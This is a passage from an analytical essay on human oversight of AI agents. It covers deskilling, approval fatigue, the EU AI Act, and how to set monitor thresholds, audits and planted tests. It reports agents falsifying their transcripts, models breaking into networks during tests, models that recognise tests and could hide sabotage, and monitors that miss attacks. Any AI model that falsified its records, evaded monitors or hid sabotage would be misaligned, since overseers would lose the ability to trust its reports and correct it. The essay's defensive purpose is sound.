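A Norwegian trial supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced ones did better while using AI, but once it was removed they were no better or worse than at the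 start, after adjusting for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while theirs tested doctors after the AI was gone.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 commentary, describes a three-year, single-centre study in which unaided detection didn't decline and the strongest doctors improved. However, the study team included developers of the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

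The evidence for lasting skill loss is therefore weak so far, and considerably weaker than the evidence for the other three effects. But these studies can't settle Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, because all the doctors had done many colonoscopies without AI. The studies also measured how well doctors do the task themselves, and noticing that an AI has done it badly may depend on somewhat different skills.

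### The case against current agent design

Mitchell and colleagues combine these effects into the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", and place much of the blame on how developers build agents. The user has to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, checking results and anticipating side effects. The information they need arrives quickly, is spread across many components, and is better suited to the agent's processing than to human attention.

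Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models on what users approve. Tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so training rewards such plans, which encourages users to read even less. This loop is plausible, even if no developer intends it, because raters' errors do pass into models during training. But they present it as a potential risk and don't show it happening in a deployed agent.

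The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It points out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that it won't happen. The paper also disputes the claim that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reader, and that no interface can fix an exhausting work schedule.

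Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies for developers and employers. Developers can make users think before approving, request approval less often, and let them review related actions together. Employers can require breaks, rotate staff and have them practise without AI. They can also choose overseers who know the work and don't benefit from approving it, and stop rewarding them for volume. The researchers also suggest watching for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They caution that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data for other purposes. Many of these proposals come from research on older kinds of automation, so it is mostly unknown how well they work for agents.

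### Testing the countermeasures

#### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

An overseer who records a verdict before seeing the AI's can't be anchored by it. This also preserves the disagreements that make a human judge useful as a second opinion. But the person has to do the whole job on every case, so AI help saves much less work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

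Milder forms of friction may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested four kinds of warning about manipulative AI replies, including some warnings that made users stop and think. None significantly improved users' ability to flag the manipulation, though users followed the AI's recommendations more often in some conditions than in others.

Asking reviewers for a blind verdict on only a random tenth of cases would take less work. This wouldn't protect the other nine tenths, but the shop could compare blind with assisted verdicts to see how much its reviewers depend on the AI.

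#### Planted test cases

Airport security already uses planted cases. Software inserts an image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners when they spot it. In the US, screeners whose monthly score is too low get more training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students looked for two rare letters, with one planted target for every three real ones. They detected 75.6% of real targets, up from 68.0%, with no significant change in false alarms. If the shop's reviewers improved as much, they would find 54 more of their 711 real flags and spend about 85 more hours reviewing.

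In another of the experiments, however, planting only one letter didn't help students find the other. Eye tracking helped explain why. Students looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often, but they didn't inspect more items overall. Planting deleted tests could therefore make reviewers better at catching deleted tests but not data theft.

Most other remedies for the rare-target effect have done worse. Becker and colleagues list failed remedies, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. Having two people search has had mixed results, although *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases was no more sensitive than double screening.

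Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airports that plant fake threats reduce this problem by telling screeners, once they spot one, that it was planted. A company could do the same for its reviewers.

#### Fewer and better requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what an approval request should contain. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine unless the user knows where the file's contents came from.

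Eighty volunteers, twenty for each version of the request, made 12 decisions each. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
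| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because they made only a dozen decisions and half the requests were bad. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information, and the statement's advantage over the log could be due to chance. As in the fact-checking experiment, people got evidence without a verdict, because the statement included what the action would do but not whether it broke the rules.

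Compared with the short description, the full statement doubled the time per decision and raised reported workload from 27 to 43 on a standard questionnaire. People might also read it less carefully by the hundredth request. Requests that use the full statement therefore need to be less frequent. Reviewing a hundred short descriptions takes 27 minutes, and reviewing a hundred full statements takes 55. But if a sandbox made 93 of the hundred requests unnecessary, as OpenAI's did, reviewing the remaining seven full statements would take under four minutes. Skipping the other 93 reviews is safe only if the sandbox contains the effects those actions could have.

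*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that asking users for confirmation at well-chosen points during a task took less total time than having them check only at the end, especially when the agent made an early mistake. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred confirming during the task. However, taking less time does not mean that users catch more dangerous actions.

#### Regular unassisted work

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended using them to teach general problem-solving strategies.

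The Polish study happened to test this remedy, and the result is discouraging. After AI was introduced, endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more unassisted work than most employers would schedule. If AI caused the fall in detection, this much practice didn't prevent it. But the study provides little evidence about whether practice is needed if the fall had another cause.

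Working without AI can also harm the people the work is for. In the same months, the Polish doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per hundred with the AI than without it. Where the work allows, an overseer can avoid this harm by finishing an unaided review and then letting the AI check it, though the unaided review still takes time.

### If the AI is reliably better

If AI does the work better than people, some loss of human skill may be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic's detection rate rises from 28.4% to 36.5% with AI and falls to 22.4% without it. The clinic still finds more adenomas than before if the AI is working for at least 43% of procedures. The Polish centres didn't see a gain that large, but the same reasoning applies wherever AI does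 improve detection.

This argument works well for observing and much routine judging. It also suggests that a person who can no longer improve on the AI's verdicts shouldn't remain as a nominal check. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task", since people who installed a computer because their own judgement wasn't good enough are badly placed to decide which of its decisions to accept.

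The argument fails when people have to intervene because the AI has broken down. The clinic's calculation assumes that the AI is unavailable on ordinary days with ordinary patients. But the shop is most likely to need people when an attacker has disabled its monitor or an agent is doing something the monitor doesn't recognise. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how the shop would cope then.

On work without an automatic test, showing that an AI overseer is reliably better than people depends on people who can label difficult cases correctly. If those people have lost the skill, the AI could stop being better after an upgrade without anyone noticing.

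Setting the standard also depends on experience of the work. Someone who has dealt with angry customers and failed refunds knows which shortcuts to forbid. Much of that knowledge never gets into written rules, so an AI that follows the rules perfectly doesn't replace it.

These functions take far fewer people than reading every transcript. A company could let most of its staff lose their routine review skills if it paid a smaller group to stay in practice. That group would rarely have to step in, so its training could look like an easy cost to cut. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

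## Which functions people should keep

If a company keeps only a few people to oversee its AI systems, it has to choose what they should do. One popular answer is that AI can observe and judge as long as a person makes the decision. Whether that is still human oversight depends on what the person contributes to the decision.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways people take part in running AI systems, distinguishes being part of a decision from overseeing it. Someone who has to click "approve" on every decision but does so without real judgement is taking part without overseeing. An overseer can stay out of most decisions, provided they are prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene. By this standard, people could still oversee a system in which AI handles nearly every case.

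The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a person's decision is in effect automated if they accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. For example, police in Durham, England, adopted a tool in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

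Frequent agreement doesn't prove that the officers deferred to the tool, since they might have reached the same conclusions without it. A more informative test is whether a person would have decided differently if the facts had been different. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) applies a similar test to machines, drawn from the theory of meaningful human control. A system responds to a reason only if it would behave differently if that reason changed. The test also works for a person who depends on an AI's report. If the report would read the same whether or not an agent had stolen customer data, the person's decision can't respond to the theft.

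### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the assumption that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them only a "pseudo-option".
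- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it through. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is too dull to hold their attention, may not be able to.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of everyone affected.

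All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues concede that the conditions are more useful for judging whether oversight is effective than whether it counts as human oversight.

The EDPS analysis uses the same conditions. It describes twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight and gives a real case for each. The table matches four of these cases to the conditions.

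| Condition | Mistaken assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Operators have the means to override the system. | Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much support job seekers got. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. |
| Epistemic access | Operators know what to do. | Judges and police in the Basque Country used a tool that scored the risk of severe partner violence, often without enough training to interpret the scores. |
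| Self-control | Operators are able to do the task. | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018. |
| Fitting intentions | Operators want to reduce risk. | Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. |

The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. The system may not detect that a case is unusual, or may have no mechanism for passing it on. Any arrangement in which an AI monitor escalates the difficult cases relies on this assumption. Explanations don't necessarily help people review an AI's output either. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and their accuracy fell when a wrong AI recommendation came with a simple, easily understood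 explanation.

The EDPS picked cases that went wrong, so they show how oversight fails but not how often. Its use of the four conditions isn't independent support for them, and two of the researchers who proposed the conditions also worked on Baum and colleagues' paper.

### A manager who sees only AI summaries

Suppose the online shop's head of engineering gets a one-page AI summary each morning of what the agents did overnight, ending with either a recommended action or "no action needed". She can stop any agent and withdraw its credentials, so she has causal power over what happens next. But if an agent did something irreversible overnight, the summary gives her only what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control".

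A page a day shouldn't strain her self-control. Her intentions may be fine too, unless her bonus depends on how much code the agents ship. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where a manager has to pick the strongest candidates while guarding against unfairness by the AI that ranks them.

Epistemic access is the condition most at risk. The manager learns nothing from a summary about the events it omits. If the summaries leave out 20% of serious incidents, she can't find more than 80%, however carefully she reads. If she recognises nine in ten of those that do appear, she finds 72% of all serious incidents. More training might help her recognise more of the incidents in the summaries, but she still wouldn't learn about the 20% left out.

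Summaries don't always reduce what a person knows, though. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, and they list preselection by software among the things that can improve epistemic access. In hiring, for example, a tool could set aside the applicants the AI had clearly treated fairly, so a person has time to examine the rest. The manager, too, knows more with a summary than with a million unread transcripts, but she can't tell how far to rely on the summary. She could start to find out by picking some transcripts to read herself and asking for the summariser's measured miss rate.

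The gap also affects who is responsible. Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as having the first three conditions: causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By that definition, the manager isn't morally responsible for stopping an incident that her summary concealed, even if she signed it off. Whoever decided that she would see only summaries may be morally responsible if they knew the risk and could have given her more information.

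### The comparison with a judge and expert witnesses

A defender of the arrangement could reply that judges regularly work this way. A judge usually can't check a DNA analysis and has to rely on an expert witness, yet nobody concludes that the laboratory decided the case. This is a good reply to the claim that relying on someone else's analysis automatically hands them the decision. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly argues that people can defer to AI as long as they remain ready to notice "defeaters", meaning evidence that the AI is mistaken or working outside its domain.

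Courts have procedures for bringing out such evidence. The other side can cross-examine the expert and call one of its own, the judge hears from witnesses who don't depend on the laboratory, and an expert who lies under oath risks prosecution.

The comparison fails because an expert witness normally answers a question about a case that someone else has brought, while the AI monitor decides which cases the manager hears about. A court would be in the manager's position if the laboratory also chose which crimes to report. A second AI is a poor substitute for an opposing expert if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Neither AI has anything to lose by giving false evidence. The shop could copy some of the courts' protections, but courts hear few cases and take a long time over each. Holding a hearing for every agent action would bring back the shortage of human attention that led the shop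 to use AI.

Keeping an independent view may also be hard in real courts. Sterz and colleagues note that a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to conclude that the risk is high and pays more attention to information that fits the score.

### What EU law requires of people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems. The shop's coding agent probably isn't one, but an agent that sifted its job applications would be. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings as opposed to companies, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

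- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires providers to make human oversight possible. As the information site *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

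Sterz and colleagues find that these rules cover causal power and epistemic access but barely address fitting intentions, because the law deals with what people do. They also note that the list in Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input, which can be just as important to understand. The manager with her daily summary, for example, sees the output but not the input.

Article 14 doesn't ban AI tools that support the overseer. It refers to interface and interpretation tools, and an AI monitor could serve as either. But people must have the abilities it lists, so an AI monitor wouldn't be enough if nobody could understand the system and overrule it. It is less clear whether a person who reads only AI summaries can "duly monitor" a system, as the article puts it.

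Courts haven't been able to settle this because Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices. It will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

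### How large the human role should be

#### Final authority

The AI Act comes close to the view that people must keep final authority but may delegate the rest. This approach doesn't require people to check everything, which they can't do, and it preserves a way to correct the AI. But as the Polish job centres show, formal authority does little good if nobody is in a position to use it.

Baum and colleagues propose that people exercise most of their authority before and after an agent acts. In their example, an AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each message herself would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect what matters to her. Instead, she sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the situations in which it must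 consult her. Later she inspects what it did and revises her instructions. She might find that a week of individually reasonable refusals has cut a student off from supervision, and realise she had never told it to prioritise students.

This is a philosophical proposal, and Baum and colleagues don't test whether people can do it well. They acknowledge that the documents and logs could create an illusion of control, and that a million written justifications are useless if no person can read them. They conclude that people should delay deploying any high-risk agent that can't meet their requirements.

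#### Judgements that stay human throughout

Others hold that people should make some judgements themselves from start to finish, especially those about people's rights or the use of force. On this view, someone who may lose their liberty has a right to be judged by a person who has weighed the case and can explain the result. If an AI selects and interprets the evidence, it has done part of the weighing, even if a person signs the decision.

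EU law requires human involvement in some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under Article 14 of the AI Act, two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the organisation using the system acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

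Having a human make the decision doesn't guarantee that rights are protected. The EDPS describes experiments in which the EU's Joint Research Centre studied recruitment and lending decisions by 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. These findings weaken the case for keeping AI out to prevent discrimination. They don't refute the view that people have a right to human judgement, because that view never depended on human judges being fairer. Excluding AI from every stage would also exclude a tool that finds evidence of a defendant's innocence.

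#### People as a temporary measure

Someone who cares only about results would have people oversee AI only until AI overseers prove better. If oversight exists to reduce harm, a person who makes it less accurate should step aside. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces. As an AI improves, human verdicts can add less to its accuracy.

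This view is most convincing for routine work, where enough cases have known answers to show that the AI is better. But showing that requires a standard for what counts as better, and the view leaves open who should set it.

#### Green's criticism

In a critique published in 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and concluded that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, give the public a false sense of security, and let vendors and government agencies avoid accountability for the harm these systems cause. Green would shift the responsibility to institutions, which would need evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats his charge that such policies create a loophole for adopting flawed algorithms.

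The criticism applies to IBM's Watson for Oncology, another of the EDPS's cases. The system sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers had relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

Green's argument is strongest against using a human reviewer as an excuse to deploy a system that would otherwise be unacceptable. Regulators can rule out some of these excuses. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that the European Commission does not consider human involvement when deciding whether a system counts as high-risk, so a company can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. Green's argument is weaker against human oversight in general. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people did catch automated systems' errors, but call the overall evidence mixed.

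### Which reasons would survive a more accurate AI

If an AI overseer were more accurate than people on every measurable task, some reasons for a human role would disappear, and others would support a smaller role than people have today.

If an AI overseer were the most accurate ever measured, the argument that AI hasn't yet earned trust would be much weaker, but it would still have some force. Models can recognise tests, so the overseer could do well on them and still let through the one act of sabotage it had a reason to hide. That risk would give people good reason to keep checking the overseer, and to keep the means of switching it off, until developers could rule it out.

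*Epistemic Deference to AI* gives a reason for human control that doesn't depend on moral or political values, namely that people can notice when an AI is wrong or facing a task beyond its abilities. This reason would be weak here, because we are assuming that the AI is better than people at noticing errors wherever anyone can measure this. People might still do better in situations nobody had foreseen, but there would be no evidence that they would.

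People would keep only part of their advantage in knowing what people want. The AI would be better at predicting what someone will say they want, because that is a measurable task. But people sometimes work out what they want only when they see a case. The head of the research group might read through a month of her agent's messages and decide to guard unpublished manuscripts more strictly than her university requires. If an AI had predicted that decision and acted on it, it would have been acting on a commitment she hadn't yet made. Two research leaders could also set different priorities in good faith, and greater accuracy wouldn't show which of them was right. People would therefore still have a reason to set the standard, but that reason would be their authority to choose rather than superior knowledge.

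Accountability would survive best as AI systems improve, because someone still chooses to deploy a system, however accurate it is. Baum and colleagues argue for "strict moral answerability". If an agent causes a kind of harm that a person's role obliges her to guard against, she owes the people affected an account of it, even if she did nothing wrong. She might show that the agent's action was justified, or admit that it was wrong but explain why she couldn't reasonably have prevented it.

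The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that kind of harm. This reply works well for a leaked manuscript, since anyone who lets an agent handle confidential documents knows that they might leak, but less well for a kind of harm that nobody had imagined.

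On this account, the manager with the incomplete summary would still have to answer to customers whose data an agent had stolen, even though she wasn't morally responsible for stopping the theft by Sterz and colleagues' definition. The agent's provider could also be fully answerable, because one party's answerability doesn't reduce the other's. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who should pay compensation.

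Accountability gives people little reason to judge individual cases themselves. An airline is accountable for a crash even though its directors weren't flying the plane, but the directors can ground the fleet. A manager accountable for AI agents needs comparable powers to limit the agents, find out what they did and withdraw them. The main exception is when someone has a right to have a person make the decision. If that right exists, a more accurate AI doesn't remove it, but respecting it will mean more wrong decisions than letting the AI decide.

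## Designing oversight shared between people and AI

A manager can limit, inspect and withdraw AI agents only if her company has already decided who monitors them, who hears about problems and who may stop the work. Suppose the online shop now runs 4,000 coding agents that each produce about four transcripts a working day, for a total of roughly a million a quarter. As in the earlier example, 1,000 of these transcripts contain misconduct, and the monitor flags 800 of those 1,000 along with 49,950 harmless ones.

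The shop has to assign the oversight functions, choose its models, set thresholds, decide what reviewers see, audit the monitor and plan for its failure. It makes sense to take these steps in order. For instance, the shop can't set a threshold until it knows which model produces the scores and how many hours its reviewers have.

### Assigning the functions

Gaube and colleagues argue that a company has to allocate oversight tasks explicitly, and they offer a template for writing the allocation down. Doing so makes it easier to spot a function that nobody has. The shop's version might look like this:

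| Function | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Points out rules that are unclear or conflict | Decide the rules and the agents' permissions |
| Observing | Reads every transcript | Decide what software logs, and look for activity it misses |
| Judging | Judges routine cases and ranks the rest | Judge the escalated cases |
| Intervening | Blocks an action or pauses an agent | Decide whether to withdraw an agent and when it may restart |
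| Checking the overseers | Re-examines verdicts and drafts test cases | Read random samples and run the audit |
| Answering for the result | Assembles the record | A named manager explains what happened and puts it right |

In the table, AI may pause an agent but not restart one, because a mistaken restart could result in the shop losing its customer database, while a mistaken pause causes only some delay.

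The shop should also be clear about how much it expects of each person. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work: a person takes over when the AI fails, a person catches the AI's errors, or the two together do better than either alone. An engineer on call for takeovers has to know what the agents are doing, so the shop needs to give her time to keep up. Planning on the third would be optimistic, because people and AI rarely did better together than either alone in the routing and assistance experiments.

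Some of the work in the table is avoidable. If the agents never need to export customer records, removing that permission takes less work than monitoring for exports.

### Choosing the overseer models

The shop can test candidate monitors on its own labelled transcripts and choose the model for the second check partly by how rarely it misses cases that the first check also misses. It must also decide how much monitoring it can afford to run on every transcript.

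One option is to have the agent's own model assess its conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this to find customers who misuse Claude. After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and to give a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

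With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But the 78% measures agreement with another AI classifier, so harm that both overlooked doesn't count as a miss.

The shop's problem is different because it worries more about the agent's conduct than the user's. With self-assessment, an agent that meant to deceive the shop would be reporting on its own conduct. A 1% false-alarm rate on a million transcripts would also produce about 10,000 false alarms, which would take about 830 hours to read at five minutes each. Self-assessment would suit the shop as an extra signal for the second check, but a separate model should still read every transcript.

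### Setting thresholds from the hours available

A monitor that outputs only yes or no gives the shop no threshold to adjust. In *From Research to Product*, Apollo Research, an evaluation company that also sells a monitoring tool, describes monitors that score a whole transcript for severity from 1 to 10. With these scores, the shop can set a threshold that flags only as many transcripts as its reviewers have time to read.

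Suppose two engineers can spare 600 hours a quarter between them. The shop reserves 250 hours for auditing transcripts the monitor cleared and 50 for tests and drills, which leaves 300 for flags. At five minutes each, that is 3,600 flags. About 700 of them should be real, so there is room for 2,900 false alarms:

highest affordable false-alarm rate = (flags people can read − real flags) / harmless transcripts = 2,900 / 999,000 = 0.29%

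The monitor's 5% rate is 17 times too high. The second AI check described earlier lowers it to 0.24% and leaves about 45 hours to spare, but it also loses 89 real cases.

The shop will need those spare hours because flags come in bursts. When the queue grows faster than the reviewers can clear it, slowing the agents until the reviewers catch up is safer than raising the threshold for flags. A higher threshold would make the monitor least sensitive just when the most is going wrong. Slowing the agents makes the people who want more output wait.

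A single threshold for everything would also waste time. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, a five-minute review costs $3.33, and it is worth doing when

probability of misconduct × harm the review would prevent > $3.33

Reviewing a transcript for a breach of coding style that costs $50 to repair is justified only if the probability of a breach exceeds about 1 in 15. For a data theft that would cost $500,000, the probability only has to exceed 1 in 150,000, so the shop would have to review almost every transcript in which theft was conceivable, which it can't do. In such cases, the shop should make the agent wait for approval or take the permission away rather than rely on review.

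### What the reviewers see

Earlier experiments support showing reviewers the evidence and the combined effect of an action before any AI verdict. The review screen should also let reviewers record two separate decisions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how people at frontier companies judge whether flagged activity is concerning and then decide on a response. If the shop's reviewers can only tick "concerning", the agent keeps running while the case waits for someone with more authority.

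Reviewers also need a record the agent couldn't have altered. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents made their transcripts show false results. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, thinks current systems are still fairly bad at concealment. He still argues that companies should treat transcripts as untrusted input and protect the software that records and displays them as carefully as any other security system. For the shop, this means showing reviewers a log kept on a separate machine that the agents can't write to.

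It is harder to say whether reviewers should know which transcripts the monitor flagged. Mixing 3,000 cleared transcripts in with the 3,062 flags would stop reviewers from assuming that everything they see is suspicious. But it would cut the share of real cases in the queue from 23% to 12%, and people miss more when targets are rarer. The shop could try both arrangements with planted cases and keep the one in which reviewers catch more.

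### Auditing what the monitor cleared

Reviewing flags tells the shop nothing about what the monitor missed, so the audit has to sample transcripts it didn't flag.

The shop's monitor clears 949,250 transcripts, of which 200 contain misconduct. Someone picking cleared transcripts at random has to read about 4,750 on average to find one of the 200, which takes nearly 400 hours at five minutes each. Most audits of a reasonable size will therefore find nothing, and the shop needs to know what it can conclude when that happens.

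If a share *p* of the cleared transcripts is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three:

no bad case in *n* random samples → the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence

| Transcripts read, all fine | Reading time | Upper limit on the rate | Missed cases this still allows |
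|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 hours | 1 in 100 | about 9,500 |
| 3,000 | 250 hours | 1 in 1,000 | about 950 |
| 14,240 | 1,190 hours | 1 in 4,750 | 200 |

The rule assumes that readers recognise every bad case. If they miss 30% of them, the limit becomes 3 / (0.7 × *n*), and the 3,000 transcripts only show that the rate is below 1 in 700.

The audit that the shop has time for could easily miss the bad cases. With 200 of them in the pile, a sample of 3,000 has a 53% chance of containing none. If the monitor were switched off, the pile would contain all 1,000 bad cases, and a clean sample of 3,000 would only just rule out that rate of 1 in 1,000. So after 250 hours of random reading, the shop could barely tell whether its monitor was on. A random audit is still worth having because it could reveal a common kind of misconduct that nobody had thought to look for, but it can't be the only check.

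#### Targeted samples

Reviewers who want to find bad cases, rather than estimate how many there are, should read the transcripts most likely to contain them. Suppose 5% of the cleared transcripts touch customer data or payments, and these contain half of the missed misconduct. That is 100 cases among about 47,500 transcripts, or one in 475, so a reader finds one every 40 hours instead of every 400. Transcripts that scored just below the threshold are also worth reading.

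If the staff choose transcripts at random within the sensitive group, the rule of three also applies to that group. If they read 1,200 of its transcripts and found nothing, the shop could estimate that the group contained at most about 120 missed cases, but the shop would learn nothing about the other 95%.

Targeted oversight depends on how well the developer can predict where problems will be. When Anthropic searched for break-ins by its models, its first scan covered only transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, including one with a fourth incident. Anthropic found the missing set while assembling files to share with METR.

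A much wider search followed. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed those transcripts and found the same four incidents again, but nothing else as severe. Because the search covered a deliberately wide collection and used a crude sign of access to select transcripts, its result depended less on anyone's list of which tests had been online.

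#### Planted cases

Planting misconduct takes far less reading, but what the shop learns from it depends on who made the planted cases and how. The UK AI Security Institute found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the institute's researchers made the test cases (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*). At those rates, a monitor would miss between 2 and 230 of the shop's 1,000 bad transcripts.

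*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), by the institute's researchers Griffin, Makins and colleagues, concludes that a miss rate from a test with planted cases is evidence about real use only if someone can justify why those cases resemble real ones. They consider how to justify this convincingly an open problem. Planted cases can also contain visible oddities that affect the monitor's judgement.

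Until someone solves that problem, the shop should treat a good score from one set of test cases as weak evidence. It can have people who didn't build the monitor make the cases using several methods, and it can plan around the worst result instead of the average. A bad result is more informative than a good one because it shows at least one kind of misconduct that the monitor misses.

### Planning for the monitor's failure

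Sooner or later the monitor will crash, miss something serious or flag it too late. If it crashes, the agents should lose the ability to do anything irreversible until it is running again. If they could carry on unmonitored, an agent or attacker able to crash the monitor would have a reason to do so.

Catching misconduct doesn't help much if nobody can act on it quickly. Rein cites an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until two and a half hours after that. At one action every ten seconds, an agent could take another 900 actions in that time. There may have been good reasons for the delay, such as wanting to understand what the agent was doing, but a company that measured only the time to the first alert would have missed the longest part of the response. The shop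 should time the whole sequence in drills, including at night, and let whoever is on call pause an agent without asking permission.

It also helps to decide in advance what must change before work resumes, because the pressure to restart begins immediately. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a recent example. After AI agents acted against real people during one of its security tests, the institute paused its riskiest tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs them. On 1 October, about two months after the incident became public (in August at the earliest), it announced that it had met these conditions and could resume most of its testing.

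### Distrust as a design principle

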